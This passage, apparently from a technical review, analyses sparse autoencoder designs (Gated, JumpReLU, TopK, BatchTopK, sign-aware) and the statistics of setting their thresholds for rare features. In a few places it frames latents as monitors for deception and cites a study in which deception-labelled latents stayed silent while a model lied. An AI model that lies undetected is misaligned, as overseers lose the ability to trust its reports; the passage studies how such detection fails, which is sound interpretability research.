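The left side is the magnitude score Mᵢ(x), so the latent outputs Mᵢ(x) when this score is above θᵢ = bᵢ − ρᵢaᵢ, and zero otherwise. This function is called JumpReLU because its output jumps from 0 to θᵢ at the threshold. If θᵢ is zero or less, there is no jump and the latent is an ordinary ReLU. The rule in the last row of the table corresponds to ρ = 1, b = 0 and a = −1, which gives θ = 1.

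An SAE can therefore use the JumpReLU directly and drop the gate path. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues did this later in 2024 in *Jumping Ahead*. They applied a fixed penalty for each active latent, regardless of its strength, and trained the thresholds with an approximate gradient. On Gemma 2 9B, the JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activation vectors more accurately than Gated SAEs with the same number of active latents. Gated SAEs still had the advantage that fewer of their latents fired on more than 10 percent of tokens.

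### What the Gated SAE experiments found

Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained Gated and ReLU SAEs on the single-layer GELU-1L, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. To offset the Gated SAEs' extra computation, they gave the ReLU SAEs 50 percent more latents. They then put the rebuilt vectors back into the language model and measured how well it still predicted text. Their score, loss recovered, is 100 percent if the model predicts as well as with the original vectors and 0 percent if it predicts as badly as with vectors of zeros.

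Gated SAEs often needed about half as many active latents as ReLU SAEs to recover the same share of the loss. At layer 20 of Gemma-7B, a Gated SAE with an L0 (the average number of active latents) of 12.3 recovered 97.1 percent, while a ReLU SAE needed an L0 of 27.8 to match it. γ stayed close to 1 for the Gated SAEs at this layer. Gated SAEs were better at every site tested in Pythia-2.8B, and at all but one of the MLP-output and residual-stream sites in Gemma-7B.

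These percentages make both designs look more accurate than they are. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) points out that replacing activations with zeros damages a model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison. The paper's largest SAE, with 16 million latents, recovered 98.2 percent of the loss on GPT-4, but GPT-4 then predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation.

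A blinded study compared how easy the latents were to interpret. Twelve raters looked at 342 latents in random order and rated whether each had an explanation: no (0), maybe (1) or yes (2). Latents from Gated SAEs scored 0.13 points higher on average, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 0 to 0.26 and a one-sided p-value of .060. The team concluded that the two kinds of latent were at least comparable. Raters concentrated on the inputs that activated a latent most strongly, so the study provides little evidence about inputs that score near the threshold, where the gate makes the most difference.

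The team also changed parts of the design one at a time, using GELU-1L:

- Untied weights did slightly worse than tied ones, despite allowing the gate to use a different direction from the magnitude.
- Fixing the scale ρᵢ at 1 made results slightly worse. This does not limit which functions the encoder can compute, since the threshold can still take any value, so ρᵢ must help by making training easier.
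- Unfreezing the decoder in the auxiliary task also reduced performance.

The team also tested whether the improvement came only from removing shrinkage. They froze a trained ReLU SAE and learned a new scale and shift for the strength of each latent. This removed the shrinkage but produced only a small part of the Gated SAE's gain. They inferred that most of the gain came from learning better directions, both for detecting features and for rebuilding the vector.

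Gao and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by a different method. For each input, they kept the set of active latents fixed and recalculated the best strengths. The strengths in ReLU SAEs rose on average, as expected if the penalty had shrunk them. However, the corrected ReLU SAEs still reconstructed less accurately than TopK SAEs.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) repeated this test on a small synthetic model and found a much larger effect. Recalculating the strengths removed 91.2 percent of the ReLU SAE's squared error and raised the strengths by 22.5 percent on average. But it also removed 64.8 percent of a TopK SAE's error, though that SAE's average strength barely changed. Much of the improvement can therefore come from correcting individual strengths that are too high or too low, which a single scale and shift for each latent cannot do.

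ReLU SAEs may also be able to gain some of the Gated SAE's advantage without retraining. Rajamanoharan and colleagues acknowledge that ReLU SAEs have many weakly active latents, which raise L0 without contributing much, and that discarding these after training might close part of the gap. Gao and colleagues found that training a ReLU SAE with a low penalty and adding a threshold later sometimes worked better than training it with a higher penalty.

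### Gates that rank latents

The TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty and no learned threshold. On each token, it keeps the k highest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero. Makhzani and Frey introduced this rule in *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013), and Gao and colleagues applied it to language models. Without a penalty on activation strength, the activations that remain are not shrunk, and the designer can set L0 directly by choosing k.

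With this rule, whether a latent fires depends on the scores of the other latents. Suppose an SAE has three latents, A, B and C, and k = 2.

| | A | B | C | TopK keeps | BatchTopK keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | A, B | A, B, C |
| Token 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 2 | A, C | C |

Latent C has the same score on both tokens but fires only on token 2. If a score of 2 means that C's feature is present, TopK misses it on token 1 because two other latents score higher. On token 2, TopK has to keep two latents, so it keeps A at 0.4, although that score may be only interference.

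Gao and colleagues listed the fixed number as a weakness of their design and suggested constraining the average instead. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) does this by ranking all the scores in a batch of n tokens together and keeping the n × k highest, however they are spread across the tokens. In the example, it keeps the four highest of six scores, so C fires on both tokens, and it drops A's weak score on token 2. In a BatchTopK SAE trained on GPT-2 Small, some tokens activated a single latent and others more than 80.

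BatchTopK ranks scores only during training, because a token's result should not depend on the other tokens in its batch. To replace the ranking after training, Bussmann and colleagues set a threshold by averaging the lowest score kept in each batch over many batches. A latent fires if its score exceeds this threshold, so the finished SAE is a JumpReLU SAE with one threshold for all latents. A feature that typically produces low scores has to exceed the same threshold as one that produces high scores.

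BatchTopK and JumpReLU soon replaced the Gated SAE as the usual choices. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) describes both as state of the art, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) still presents BatchTopK with a global threshold at inference. Both designs keep the Gated SAE's threshold but drop its second path.

There is some evidence that ranking reduces false alarms. Gao and colleagues generated simple explanations of latents as patterns of tokens, then measured the share of each latent's activations that its pattern accounted for. This share was more than 1.5 times as high for TopK latents as for ReLU latents, with only slightly lower precision, which suggests that the TopK latents had fewer spurious activations. These explanations can capture only simple token patterns, so they would be of little use for a feature such as deception.

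### A gate with two sides

All these latents can only be zero or positive, which causes a problem when two features point in opposite directions. Bal trained a TopK SAE on a synthetic model that stored 22 features in eight dimensions. Judged only by whether a latent lay along the same line as each feature, the SAE had found all 22. But for two of them, the matching latent never fired in 500 inputs that contained the feature. Each of these two latents pointed almost exactly opposite to its matched feature and fired for a different feature on the same line. Better training would not fix this, because a single latent that cannot be negative cannot represent two opposite features.

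Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, let one latent take both positive and negative values. Its gate score has two thresholds, δ⁺ and δ⁻:

- above δ⁺, the latent fires with a positive strength;
- below −δ⁻, it fires with a negative strength;
- in between, it is zero.

The magnitude comes from a separate calculation, as in the Gated SAE, so the thresholds do not reduce the strengths. Training again uses an auxiliary reconstruction with a frozen decoder. When the team removed this part in a test on Pythia-1B, 98 percent of the latents stopped firing. Using a different scale for each sign made almost no difference, and the team recommends a simpler version with one scale and one threshold.

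If every feature had an opposite, this design would need only half as many latents. The team therefore compared sign-aware SAEs of 16,384 latents with Gated SAEs of 32,768, at three sites in each of two models. With 64 latents active on average, the smaller SAEs explained nearly the same share of the variance, from 0.8 percentage points less to 2.2 points more. But many latents in the larger SAEs were dead. In one comparison on Pythia-1B, 73 percent of the Gated SAE's latents never fired, leaving about 8,800 in use. The sign-aware SAE used nearly all of its 16,384, almost twice as many.

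Full-width sign-aware SAEs were less reliable. Their reconstructions collapsed in some runs at one site in SmolLM3-3B. The team traced the collapse to the point in training when the thresholds began to change, and prevented it by starting with small thresholds and resetting the thresholds of dead latents.

The positive and negative sides of a latent usually do not have opposite meanings. Judges who did not know which SAE a latent came from rarely found an opposition they could name. The SAE mostly uses the second side to represent another feature, which reduces accuracy if the two features are not true opposites. For example, two features at right angles lose half of their squared length on average when they share a direction. A detector built on such a latent needs a separate label and threshold for each side, since strongly negative values of a "deception" latent may have nothing to do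 with honesty.

### How closely do these encoders match the statistical models?

The papers on SAEs compare their designs with the Lasso, a form of regression that shrinks its coefficients by penalizing their size. Gao and colleagues relate their recalculation of strengths to the relaxed Lasso, which selects predictors first and then re-estimates their effects. Rajamanoharan and colleagues note that k-SVD, an older method for learning directions, also works in two stages. *AbsTopK* (2025) shows that the ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK functions each solve a small optimization problem, which is to stay close to a score while keeping a penalty low. The penalty is on size for ReLU and on the number of active latents for JumpReLU and TopK.

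The parallels with Tobit and hurdle models in the next table are additional to those the papers draw.

| Encoder | What decides presence | What sets strength | Closest regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Whether a weighted sum is above zero | The same sum | Tobit |
| Tied gate or JumpReLU | Whether a weighted sum is above a threshold | The same sum, with its own origin | Tobit with a minimum amount |
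| Untied gate | A weighted sum with its own weights | A sum with different weights | Cragg's hurdle model |
| TopK | The rank of a score on that token | The score itself | None of these |

A tied gate uses one set of weights for both presence and strength, as Tobit does. It differs from Tobit only in allowing the smallest nonzero strength to be above zero. It can represent toads that never call for less than ten seconds, but not a habitat that affects whether toads are present without affecting how long they call. An untied gate, like Cragg's model, can represent both.

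Tied gates did no worse than untied ones on GELU-1L, so in that model the direction used to estimate a feature's strength also seems adequate for detecting it. But the test measured only reconstruction and L0, so it would have missed a direction that improved detection without improving reconstruction.

The whole comparison is limited because a statistician fitting a hurdle model has a recorded outcome for every case, including the zeros, while an SAE has no record of which features were present. Its zeros are outputs, and training keeps them if they allow a good reconstruction with a low sparsity penalty. Omitting a feature at strength 0.1 adds about 0.01 to the squared error, while omitting the same feature at strength 1 adds 1. In the presence part of a hurdle model, both omissions would count equally.

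The two parts of a hurdle model can also be fitted separately, whereas an SAE learns its gates, magnitudes and directions together, and each latent's best output depends on what the others contribute. An SAE's gate also does not give a probability. Tobit and Cragg's model both include random noise, so an index slightly above zero makes a positive outcome only a little more likely than not, but an SAE's gate is already fully open at that point.

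*Priors in Time* (2025) treats the training objectives of several SAE designs as statistical models by asking what prior beliefs would justify them. Under the prior implied by BatchTopK, the number of active latents is drawn independently for each token, and every set of latents of that size is equally likely. This resembles a spike-and-slab prior that gives every latent the same probability of being present, so before the activation vector is observed, a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge is as likely to be active as a latent for commas.

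## Where does training set the gate, and what does rarity change?

A JumpReLU latent fires when its score exceeds a threshold. Training sets this threshold without labels showing when the feature is present, based only on how much the latent helps reconstruct the activation vector and a fixed penalty for firing. A statistician looking for a rare event would set the threshold from the event's base rate and the harm done by misses and false alarms, which can give a very different threshold.

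### The price of firing

Rajamanoharan and colleagues train JumpReLU SAEs to minimize

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of latents that fire)

The sparsity penalty λ is in units of squared error. The team scales the activation vectors to an average squared length of 1, so at λ = 0.01, firing a latent lowers the total loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than 1 percent of that average.

For a single latent, let r be what remains of x after subtracting the decoder's offset and the contributions of all the other active latents. If the latent stays off, the squared error is ‖r‖². If it fires at strength θ along its direction d, which has length 1, the squared error is ‖r − θd‖². Firing therefore saves

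J = ‖r‖² − ‖r − θd‖² = 2θ(d · r) − θ²

Here d · r is the amount that the other latents leave unexplained along this latent's direction. Firing lowers the error by θ² if that amount is exactly θ, and raises it by θ² if the amount is zero.

Now let θ be the threshold. Raising it slightly switches the latent off for inputs whose scores were just above it. On each of those inputs, the loss rises by J and falls by λ. The slope of the average loss is therefore

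(E[J | score = θ] − λ) × p(θ)

where E[J | score = θ] is the average saving among inputs whose score is exactly at the threshold, and p(θ) is the density of scores there. Training raises the threshold when the average saving is less than λ and lowers it when the saving is more than λ, so it settles where the two are equal.

This condition depends only on inputs whose scores are at the threshold. If a feature is present but its score is far below the threshold, missing it doesn't affect the threshold. The miss doesn't change the latent's weights either, because no gradient passes back through a closed gate. A false alarm far above the threshold does change the weights, because it adds to the reconstruction error. The sparsity penalty directly affects only the thresholds, and all other parameters are trained on the reconstruction error alone.

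### Learning from the few scores near the threshold

Within a single batch of tokens, a tiny change in the threshold has no effect unless it crosses a score. Training therefore estimates the slope from the scores in a narrow window around the threshold. It calculates the saving minus λ for each of these scores, adds up the results, and divides by Nε, where N is the number of tokens in the batch and ε is the window's width. This is a kernel density estimate, a standard way to estimate how common values near a point are. If the window is too narrow, it contains too few scores for a reliable average, but widening it brings in inputs that are not really at the threshold.

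The team used a window width of 0.001 and batches of 4,096 tokens. Suppose a feature is present on one token in ten, with scores spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 when it is present. On average, 0.8 of these scores per batch fall in the window. If the feature is instead present on one token in 10,000, a score falls in the window only about once every 1,200 batches, or five million tokens. The team trained on 8 billion tokens, which would give the rarer feature's threshold about 1,600 useful scores.

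Each score also gives only a rough estimate of the saving. The training formula underestimates the saving by θ² when the score is just above the threshold and overestimates it by θ² when the score is just below. These errors cancel out when many scores fall on both sides, but a latent for a rare feature gets these scores one at a time.

In the comments on *JumpReLU SAEs early access to Gemma 2 SAEs*, the team acknowledges that the estimate is in "a very high variance regime", with hardly any scores in the window even for the most frequent latents. They think it works because each step moves the threshold only slightly, so the noise averages out, and because the penalty matters mainly for latents that fire often. Increasing the batch size with the total number of tokens fixed did not particularly help. They suspect that a single window width is too narrow for some latents and too wide for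 others, but they had no reliable way to adjust it during training.

The team's evidence that training works is that the SAEs reconstruct well for a given L0. Frequent latents affect reconstruction and L0 the most, so a badly placed threshold on a latent that fires once in 10,000 tokens would hardly change either.

Thresholds can also lag behind changes in the scores. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes JumpReLU SAEs trained toward a target of 256 active latents, with random noise added to the scores before the gate. At the two noisiest settings, the average number of active latents fell to 122 and 203 because the noise pushed scores below their thresholds faster than training could lower the thresholds.

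The best window width depends on the scale of the data. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial data with known features, uses a width of 1.0 and adjusts λ automatically to reach a chosen L0. JumpReLU SAEs performed well on this benchmark and had few dead latents. The width equals the starting threshold in both the benchmark and the original paper.

Rarity slows other parts of training too. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) shows that for an isolated feature, the average correction to the decoder is proportional to how often the feature is active. It proposes a rescaled update that removes this factor.

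Another option is to train on text where the feature is more common. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained JumpReLU SAEs on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers, with the same window width of 0.001. Suppose a medical feature is present on one token in 10,000 in general text and one in 100 in medical text, and its scores are again spread evenly up to 0.5. Training on 50 million tokens would put about 10 of its scores in the window with general text and about 1,000 with medical text. The medical SAEs explained 15 to 20 percent more variance than general-purpose ones, but explained variance measures reconstruction, so this does not show that their thresholds were better placed.

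### Two special cases

The condition that the average saving equals λ has a simple solution in two special cases. Both solutions are derived here and do not come from the JumpReLU paper.

In the first case the latent is isolated, meaning that no other latent explains anything along its direction and its score measures the full amount there. At the threshold d · r equals θ, so firing saves θ², and the threshold settles at

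θ = √λ

The base rate does not appear in this formula. Firing reduces the reconstruction error even when the score comes entirely from interference, so training does not discourage it. With λ = 0.01, the latent fires on any score above 0.1, however rare its feature is.

In the second case, other latents already explain all the interference, so d · r is zero when the feature is absent. When the feature is present, assume that the score is right on average about its strength. Let q be the presence probability at the threshold, which is the share of inputs with that score that really have the feature. The average of d · r is then qθ, and the average saving is 2qθ² − θ². Setting this equal to λ gives

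q = 1/2 + λ/(2θ²)

The gate should open only when the presence probability exceeds a threshold, which rises as the score falls. With λ = 0.01, the threshold is 52 percent at a score of 0.5, 62.5 percent at 0.2 and 100 percent at 0.1.

This rule penalizes misses and false alarms about equally when θ² is much larger than λ. Firing when the feature is absent raises the loss by θ² + λ compared with the correct choice, and staying off when it is present raises it by θ² − λ. The base rate now matters, because the same score is weaker evidence for a rare feature than for a common one.

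Real latents are likely to fall between the two cases. If the other latents leave a share a of the interference unexplained, the average saving is

θ²(2q + 2a(1 − q) − 1)

When a is more than one half, this is positive even if q is zero, so a latent can gain from firing on interference alone. A latent that seems to detect a rare feature may therefore mostly be filling in for features that have no latent of their own.

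### The best threshold for a known base rate

A spike-and-slab model includes the base rate from the start. In the simplest version, a feature's score is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and its mean is 0 when the feature is absent and μ when it is present. Let π be the base rate, c_FP the cost of a false alarm and c_FN the cost of a miss. Flagging a case is worthwhile when the presence probability times c_FN is greater than the absence probability times c_FP. By Bayes' rule, this happens above the threshold

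t = μ/2 + (1/μ) ln[(1 − π)c_FP / (π c_FN)]

The first term is the midpoint between the two means. The second term raises the threshold for rare features and lowers it when misses are heavily penalized. The table gives results for μ = 4.

| Base rate | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Threshold | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2.00 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 1% | 1 | 3.15 | 80% | 91% |
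| 0.01% | 1 | 4.30 | 38% | 82% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 3.15 | 80% | 9% |

At a base rate of 0.01 percent, 100 tokens in a million have the feature. A threshold of 2 finds 98 of them but also flags about 22,700 tokens without the feature. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the best threshold is 4.30, which finds 38 and wrongly flags about 8. If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the best threshold finds 80 and wrongly flags about 810.

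The second and fourth rows have almost the same threshold, and therefore almost the same recall, because making a feature 100 times rarer and 100 times more costly to miss barely changes the ratio in the formula. Precision is much lower for the rarer feature. With equal costs and a base rate of 0.01 percent, the separation μ would have to rise from 4 to 6.7 to keep recall at 97.7 percent.

Weaker separation makes the problem much worse. With μ = 2, a base rate of 0.01 percent and equal costs, the threshold is 5.6 and recall is 0.016 percent. The detector would find the feature about once in 64 million tokens, although it is present on 6,400 of them.

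When a feature is rare enough, the best gate may never open. In the toy example that Rajamanoharan and colleagues used for the Gated SAE, where the feature is present half the time, the strongest evidence for presence is a score of 2.67, which is 28.8 times as likely when the feature is present as when it is absent. Higher scores are weaker evidence because scores vary less when the feature is present. If the base rate were below about 3.4 percent, the feature would more likely be absent than present even at a score of 2.67, so a gate that treats misses and false alarms as equally bad should stay closed at every score. At a base rate of one in 10,000, a miss would have to be about 350 times as bad as a false alarm to justify opening the gate at any score.

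The two special cases of SAE training give different thresholds when μ = 4, the base rate is 0.01 percent, λ = 1, and the score equals the true strength whenever the feature is present. An isolated latent has a threshold of 1. In a million tokens, it fires on nearly all of the 100 that have the feature and on about 159,000 that don't. If other latents explain the interference, the threshold is 4.33, and the latent finds 37 of the 100 with about 7 false alarms. Each threshold minimizes the training loss in its own case, but neither depends on how serious a missed feature would be.

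### One price for every latent

A single λ applies the same penalty each time a latent fires, whether the latent represents commas or deception. A latent that fires half as often reduces total error by half as much and incurs half the total penalty, so the base rate cancels out and rarity is not penalized directly. But a single λ does exclude weak features, because in both special cases no latent fires at a strength below √λ. With λ = 0.01, that threshold is 0.1, so a feature that appears at strength 0.08 never activates its latent, even if it is common.

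If all latents were isolated, a single λ would give them all the same threshold, √λ. BatchTopK SAEs impose a shared threshold by design. When thresholds differ in a JumpReLU SAE, the reasons may include overlap between latents, scores that estimate strength inaccurately, and training noise.

TopK does not penalize a latent for firing, but a latent can still miss its feature because other latents outrank it. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) tests whether latents in TopK SAEs stay active when the text is paraphrased, and calls a feature rare if its activation frequency is between 0.5 and 5 percent. A feature present on one token in 10,000 is at least 50 times rarer than any feature in that range. Applying a single threshold to a trained TopK SAE removes the competition between latents but changes which ones fire. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) notes that the thresholded version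 matches the original in the average number of active latents but not token by token.

A version of the JumpReLU loss has a similar effect. To reach a chosen number T of active latents, Rajamanoharan and colleagues replace the fixed charge with

λ(L/T − 1)²

where L is the number of latents that fire on the token. If L latents are already active, one more changes this penalty by λ(2(L − T) + 1)/T². With a target of 50 and λ = 1, the value the team used, an extra latent costs 0.0004 when 50 are active and 0.0164 when 70 are active. When only 30 are active, it lowers the penalty by 0.0156, so the loss rewards firing. Each latent still has only one threshold, which reflects the average price on tokens where its score is close to that threshold. A feature that occurs mostly in passages with many active latents will therefore tend to get a higher threshold than one that occurs in simpler text.

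Training could also penalize some latents more than others. *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* discusses a proposal from Google DeepMind to change the penalty so that fewer latents fire very often. One reader objects that some frequent latents may represent real properties of the model, such as features with several dimensions. Splitting these into rarer latents could make them look more interpretable while describing the model less accurately. In the isolated case, dividing a rare feature's penalty λ by four halves its threshold, which admits missed cases but also more interference.

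### Estimating the base rate without labels

The formula for the best threshold needs a base rate, which is usually unknown. Johnstone and Silverman (2004), in *Needles and straw in haystacks*, estimate it from the scores themselves. They use a spike-and-slab model in which the hidden strength comes from the slab, centered on zero, with probability w, and each score adds normal noise with standard deviation 1. If g is the density of scores when a signal is present, the density of all scores is

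(1 − w)φ(x) + w g(x)

where φ is the standard normal density. They choose the w that makes the observed scores most probable. If many scores are too large to be noise, w comes out high and the threshold low. If almost all of them look like noise, w is small and the threshold is high. Using the data to choose the prior in this way is called empirical Bayes.

For each score, the method then reports the posterior median, the value that the hidden strength is equally likely to be above or below. For a positive score, the median is zero unless the strength is more likely than not to be positive, so the threshold is close to that of the equal-cost rule.

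To show why the threshold should depend on sparsity, Johnstone and Silverman created images of 10,000 pixels, with between 5 and 10,000 of them nonzero, and added noise. Without a threshold, the mean squared error is 1. For the sparsest images, the best threshold was the highest they tried, √(2 ln 10,000), or 4.29, which reduced the error to 0.01 or less. When every pixel was nonzero, having no threshold worked best. They call the results "disastrous" when a threshold suited to sparse images is used on dense ones, or the reverse.

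They then compared methods on sequences of 1,000 values. The first two rows of the table give the total squared error they measured, averaged over 100 runs. The other two rows follow from the set-up.

| Method | 5 present, strength 3 | 5 present, strength 7 | 500 present, strength 3 | 500 present, strength 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical Bayes, posterior median | 36 | 8 | 857 | 658 |
| Fixed threshold of 3.72 | 39 | 7 | 3,672 | 505 |
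| No threshold | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Always report zero | 45 | 245 | 4,500 | 24,500 |

The fixed threshold does slightly better for strong signals but fails badly when half the values have moderate signals. Adapting the threshold cannot solve the problem in the first column, where only five values in 1,000 have a signal of strength 3. The empirical Bayes method has an error of 36 there, only a little better than the 45 from always reporting zero.

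In principle, the same method could estimate a base rate for each latent from unlabeled text, but it requires knowing how scores are distributed when the feature is absent. Johnstone and Silverman assume independent normal noise, while a latent's interference comes from other features, some of them related in meaning. If interference produces more high scores than a normal distribution would, the fit will attribute some of them to the feature, making the estimated base rate w too large and the threshold too low.

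### When no threshold works

Abraham, Castillo and Roquain (2021), in *Sharp multiple testing boundary for sparse sequences*, calculated how strong rare signals must be for any method to find them reliably. They consider n independent scores, of which s contain a signal, with normal noise of standard deviation 1. They measure error as the false discovery rate (the average share of flagged cases that have no signal) plus the false negative rate. A method that flags nothing makes no false discoveries but misses every signal, so its total error is 1.

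The limit depends on how far the signal strength is above or below √(2 ln(n/s)). If every signal has strength

μ = √(2 ln(n/s)) + b

then the lowest total error that any method can guarantee approaches the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds b, as n and s grow and signals become rarer. For b = 2 this is 2.3 percent, for b = 0 it is 50 percent, and for b = −1 it is 84 percent. As b falls further, the best possible method becomes no better than flagging nothing.

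The square root is 3.03 for a base rate of 1 percent, 4.29 for 0.01 percent and 5.26 for one in a million. The required strength therefore rises slowly with rarity, but small shortfalls matter. The earlier example with μ = 2 and a base rate of 0.01 percent is 2.29 below the limit, so almost every error is a miss. The limit also agrees with the threshold formula, which with equal costs gives a recall of exactly 50 percent when μ equals √(2 ln((1 − π)/π)). This value nearly equals the limit when π is small.

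Near the limit, the best methods make almost all their errors by missing signals. Abraham and colleagues prove that tolerating a fixed rate of false discoveries does not reduce the false negative rate below this limit, unless the method flags far more cases than there are signals. A base rate of 0.01 percent is still some way from the mathematical limit, though. At that rate, with μ = 4, lowering the threshold from 4.30 to 3.58 raises recall from 38 to 66 percent and lowers precision from 82 to 28 percent. This increases the sum of the false discovery and false negative rates, but it may be worthwhile for someone who can check the extra cases.

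Abraham and colleagues show that an empirical Bayes rule can reach the limit without being given the base rate. The rule flags each case whose estimated probability of having no signal is below a fixed cut-off, such as 0.3 or 0.5. An earlier paper, *On spike and slab empirical Bayes multiple testing* (2018), proves upper bounds on the false discovery rate for rules of this kind.

When signals vary in strength, the limit of the total error depends mainly on what fraction of them are too weak to detect. For example, if strengths are spread evenly from zero to twice the threshold √(2 ln(n/s)), about half the signals fall below the threshold and the total error approaches one half. A latent could therefore detect strong instances of a feature reliably and still have low recall overall.

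The critical strength also depends on the shape of the noise. The paper covers noise whose density falls off as exp(−|x|^ζ/ζ), where ζ = 2 is the normal distribution and smaller values make extreme scores more common. At a base rate of 0.01 percent, the critical strength is 4.3 standard deviations of the noise for ζ = 2 and about 5.1 for ζ = 1.5. Interference with occasional large values would therefore make a rare feature harder to detect than normal noise with the same standard deviation would.

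These limits apply to a given set of scores, so a detector with better scores can do better. Averaging scores from five tokens that all have the feature and have independent errors would increase a separation of 2 to 2√5, or about 4.47, just above the critical strength for a base rate of 0.01 percent. The gain is smaller if the tokens share errors, as neighboring tokens in a response probably do.

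## Why are rare features missed even when common ones are found?

An SAE computes no useful score for many rare features, so lowering the threshold doesn't help detect them. The right fix depends on why a feature was missed. Three causes are common: no latent represents the feature, a latent represents it but its gate stays closed, or a more specific latent fires in its place.

### Three causes of a miss

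Suppose a language model has features for okapis, dogs and golden retrievers, and an SAE reads its activation vectors.

Okapis come up so rarely that training never produced a latent for them. On a passage about an okapi, latents for giraffes and zebras may fire, and the part of the activation they don't capture becomes reconstruction error. Changing the giraffe latent's threshold would not make it an okapi detector.

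Dogs do have a latent, with a threshold of 0.3. A passage that mentions a dog only in passing has the dog feature at strength 0.2, so the gate stays closed. A threshold of 0.15 would catch this passage but also let in more interference.

Golden retrievers are also dogs, so their activation vectors contain both features. If the two directions are perpendicular and both strengths are 1, a JumpReLU SAE can rebuild the vector by firing a dog latent and a retriever latent, with a sparsity penalty of 2λ. It can also point the retriever latent halfway between the two directions and fire it alone at strength 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the second has a penalty of only λ, so training favors it. The dog latent then has to stay off for retrievers, which it can do by subtracting the retriever strength from the dog strength, giving 1 for other dogs and 0 for retrievers.

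This is feature absorption, which David Chanin and colleagues described in 2024. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, summarize it as specific features taking the place of general ones. Suppose retrievers make up 5 percent of dog mentions, and the dog latent has a recall of 95 percent overall but zero for retrievers. Retriever mentions and text without dogs both score 0, so no threshold separates them. If the encoder subtracts only half of the retriever strength, retriever mentions score 0.5 and a lower threshold can recover them.

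| Cause | Scores on the missed cases | Does a lower threshold help? | What else can help |
|---|---|---|---|
| No latent | No latent responds reliably | No | A larger SAE, more text with the feature, or a linear probe |
| Closed gate | The right latent scores just below its threshold | Yes, with more false alarms | An encoder that separates the scores better |
| Absorption | The general latent scores near zero and a specific one fires | Only if absorption is partial | Flagging the feature when either latent fires |

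Any of these could have contributed to the result in *The Secret Agenda*, where latents labeled as deception stayed inactive while a model lied. The labels could also have been wrong.

### How common must a concept be to get a latent?

Rare features are at a disadvantage because features compete for latents, not because of the penalty λ. A latent for a feature of strength f, present on a share p of tokens, lowers the average loss by about p(f² − λ). An SAE with fewer latents than the model has features therefore lowers the loss most by representing the common ones.

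Templeton and colleagues (2024) saw this pattern with places as well as chemical elements. Their SAEs had latents for some San Francisco neighborhoods but not for smaller places such as coffee shops and street intersections. According to *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024), Templeton's team suggested that an SAE might need a billion latents to capture a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

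A simple calculation gives the same proportion. Under Zipf's law, which word frequencies roughly follow, the r-th most common concept has a frequency proportional to 1/r. If latents go to the most common concepts first, capturing a concept ten times rarer requires an SAE ten times larger. If frequencies fall more slowly, in proportion to 1/√r, it requires an SAE a hundred times larger.

Song and colleagues measured how an SAE divides its latents among features when the true features are known. They created 800 features in ten equal groups with Zipf-distributed frequencies, then trained a TopK SAE with only 80 latents. The number of latents per group was roughly proportional to the group's frequency raised to the power 1.4. By that formula, the most common group gets about 38 latents for its 80 features, and the rarest group, which is a tenth as common, gets one or two.

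A bigger SAE is not always enough to find rare features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) gave their SAEs exactly as many latents as there were features, 3,200, and set L0 to 20, the true average number of active features. Each feature's activation was a random on-off variable for presence multiplied by a random strength. The features' base rates ranged from about 6 percent down to one in 316,000, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale.

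All four SAE designs explained about 71 percent of the variance. But BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, and TopK recovered 43 percent, almost all of them among the most common. If each design recovered exactly the most common features, the rarest one it found would have a base rate of about one in 35 for the first three designs and one in 1,100 for TopK. About 35 percent of the features were rarer than one in 10,000.

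Explained variance can stay high even when rare features are missed, because the most common 43 percent of features account for about 99 percent of all feature occurrences in these data. Rarity was only part of the problem. When every feature had the same base rate of 0.625 percent, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them, while BatchTopK closely matched only 3 of the 3,200.

The true features of a real model are unknown, but researchers can train an SAE twice from different random starting points and check whether the same latents appear. Song and colleagues did this with TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M and matched latents between the two runs.

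| Activations per million tokens | Latents | Average cosine similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700–592,000 | 33 | 0.96 |

A feature with a base rate of one in 10,000 would fall in the middle row if its latent fired only when the feature was present. The rarest latents vary the most between runs, so a latent for a very rare concept may appear in one SAE but not in the next. The table leaves out every feature that neither SAE learned, because those features have no latents.

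### Giving rare features more weight

If rare features are missed because they contribute little to the average loss, one remedy is to make them contribute more. Muhamed and colleagues tried this in two ways.

The first is a specialized SAE, made by taking a general SAE and training it further on passages from a large collection that resemble a small set of example texts. For physics, the examples were 9,200 tokens from research papers, and the search retrieved 13.9 million tokens of general web text. When the specialized SAE's reconstructions replaced a language model's activations, the model predicted physics papers better than it did with reconstructions from an SAE trained further on general text, at the same L0.

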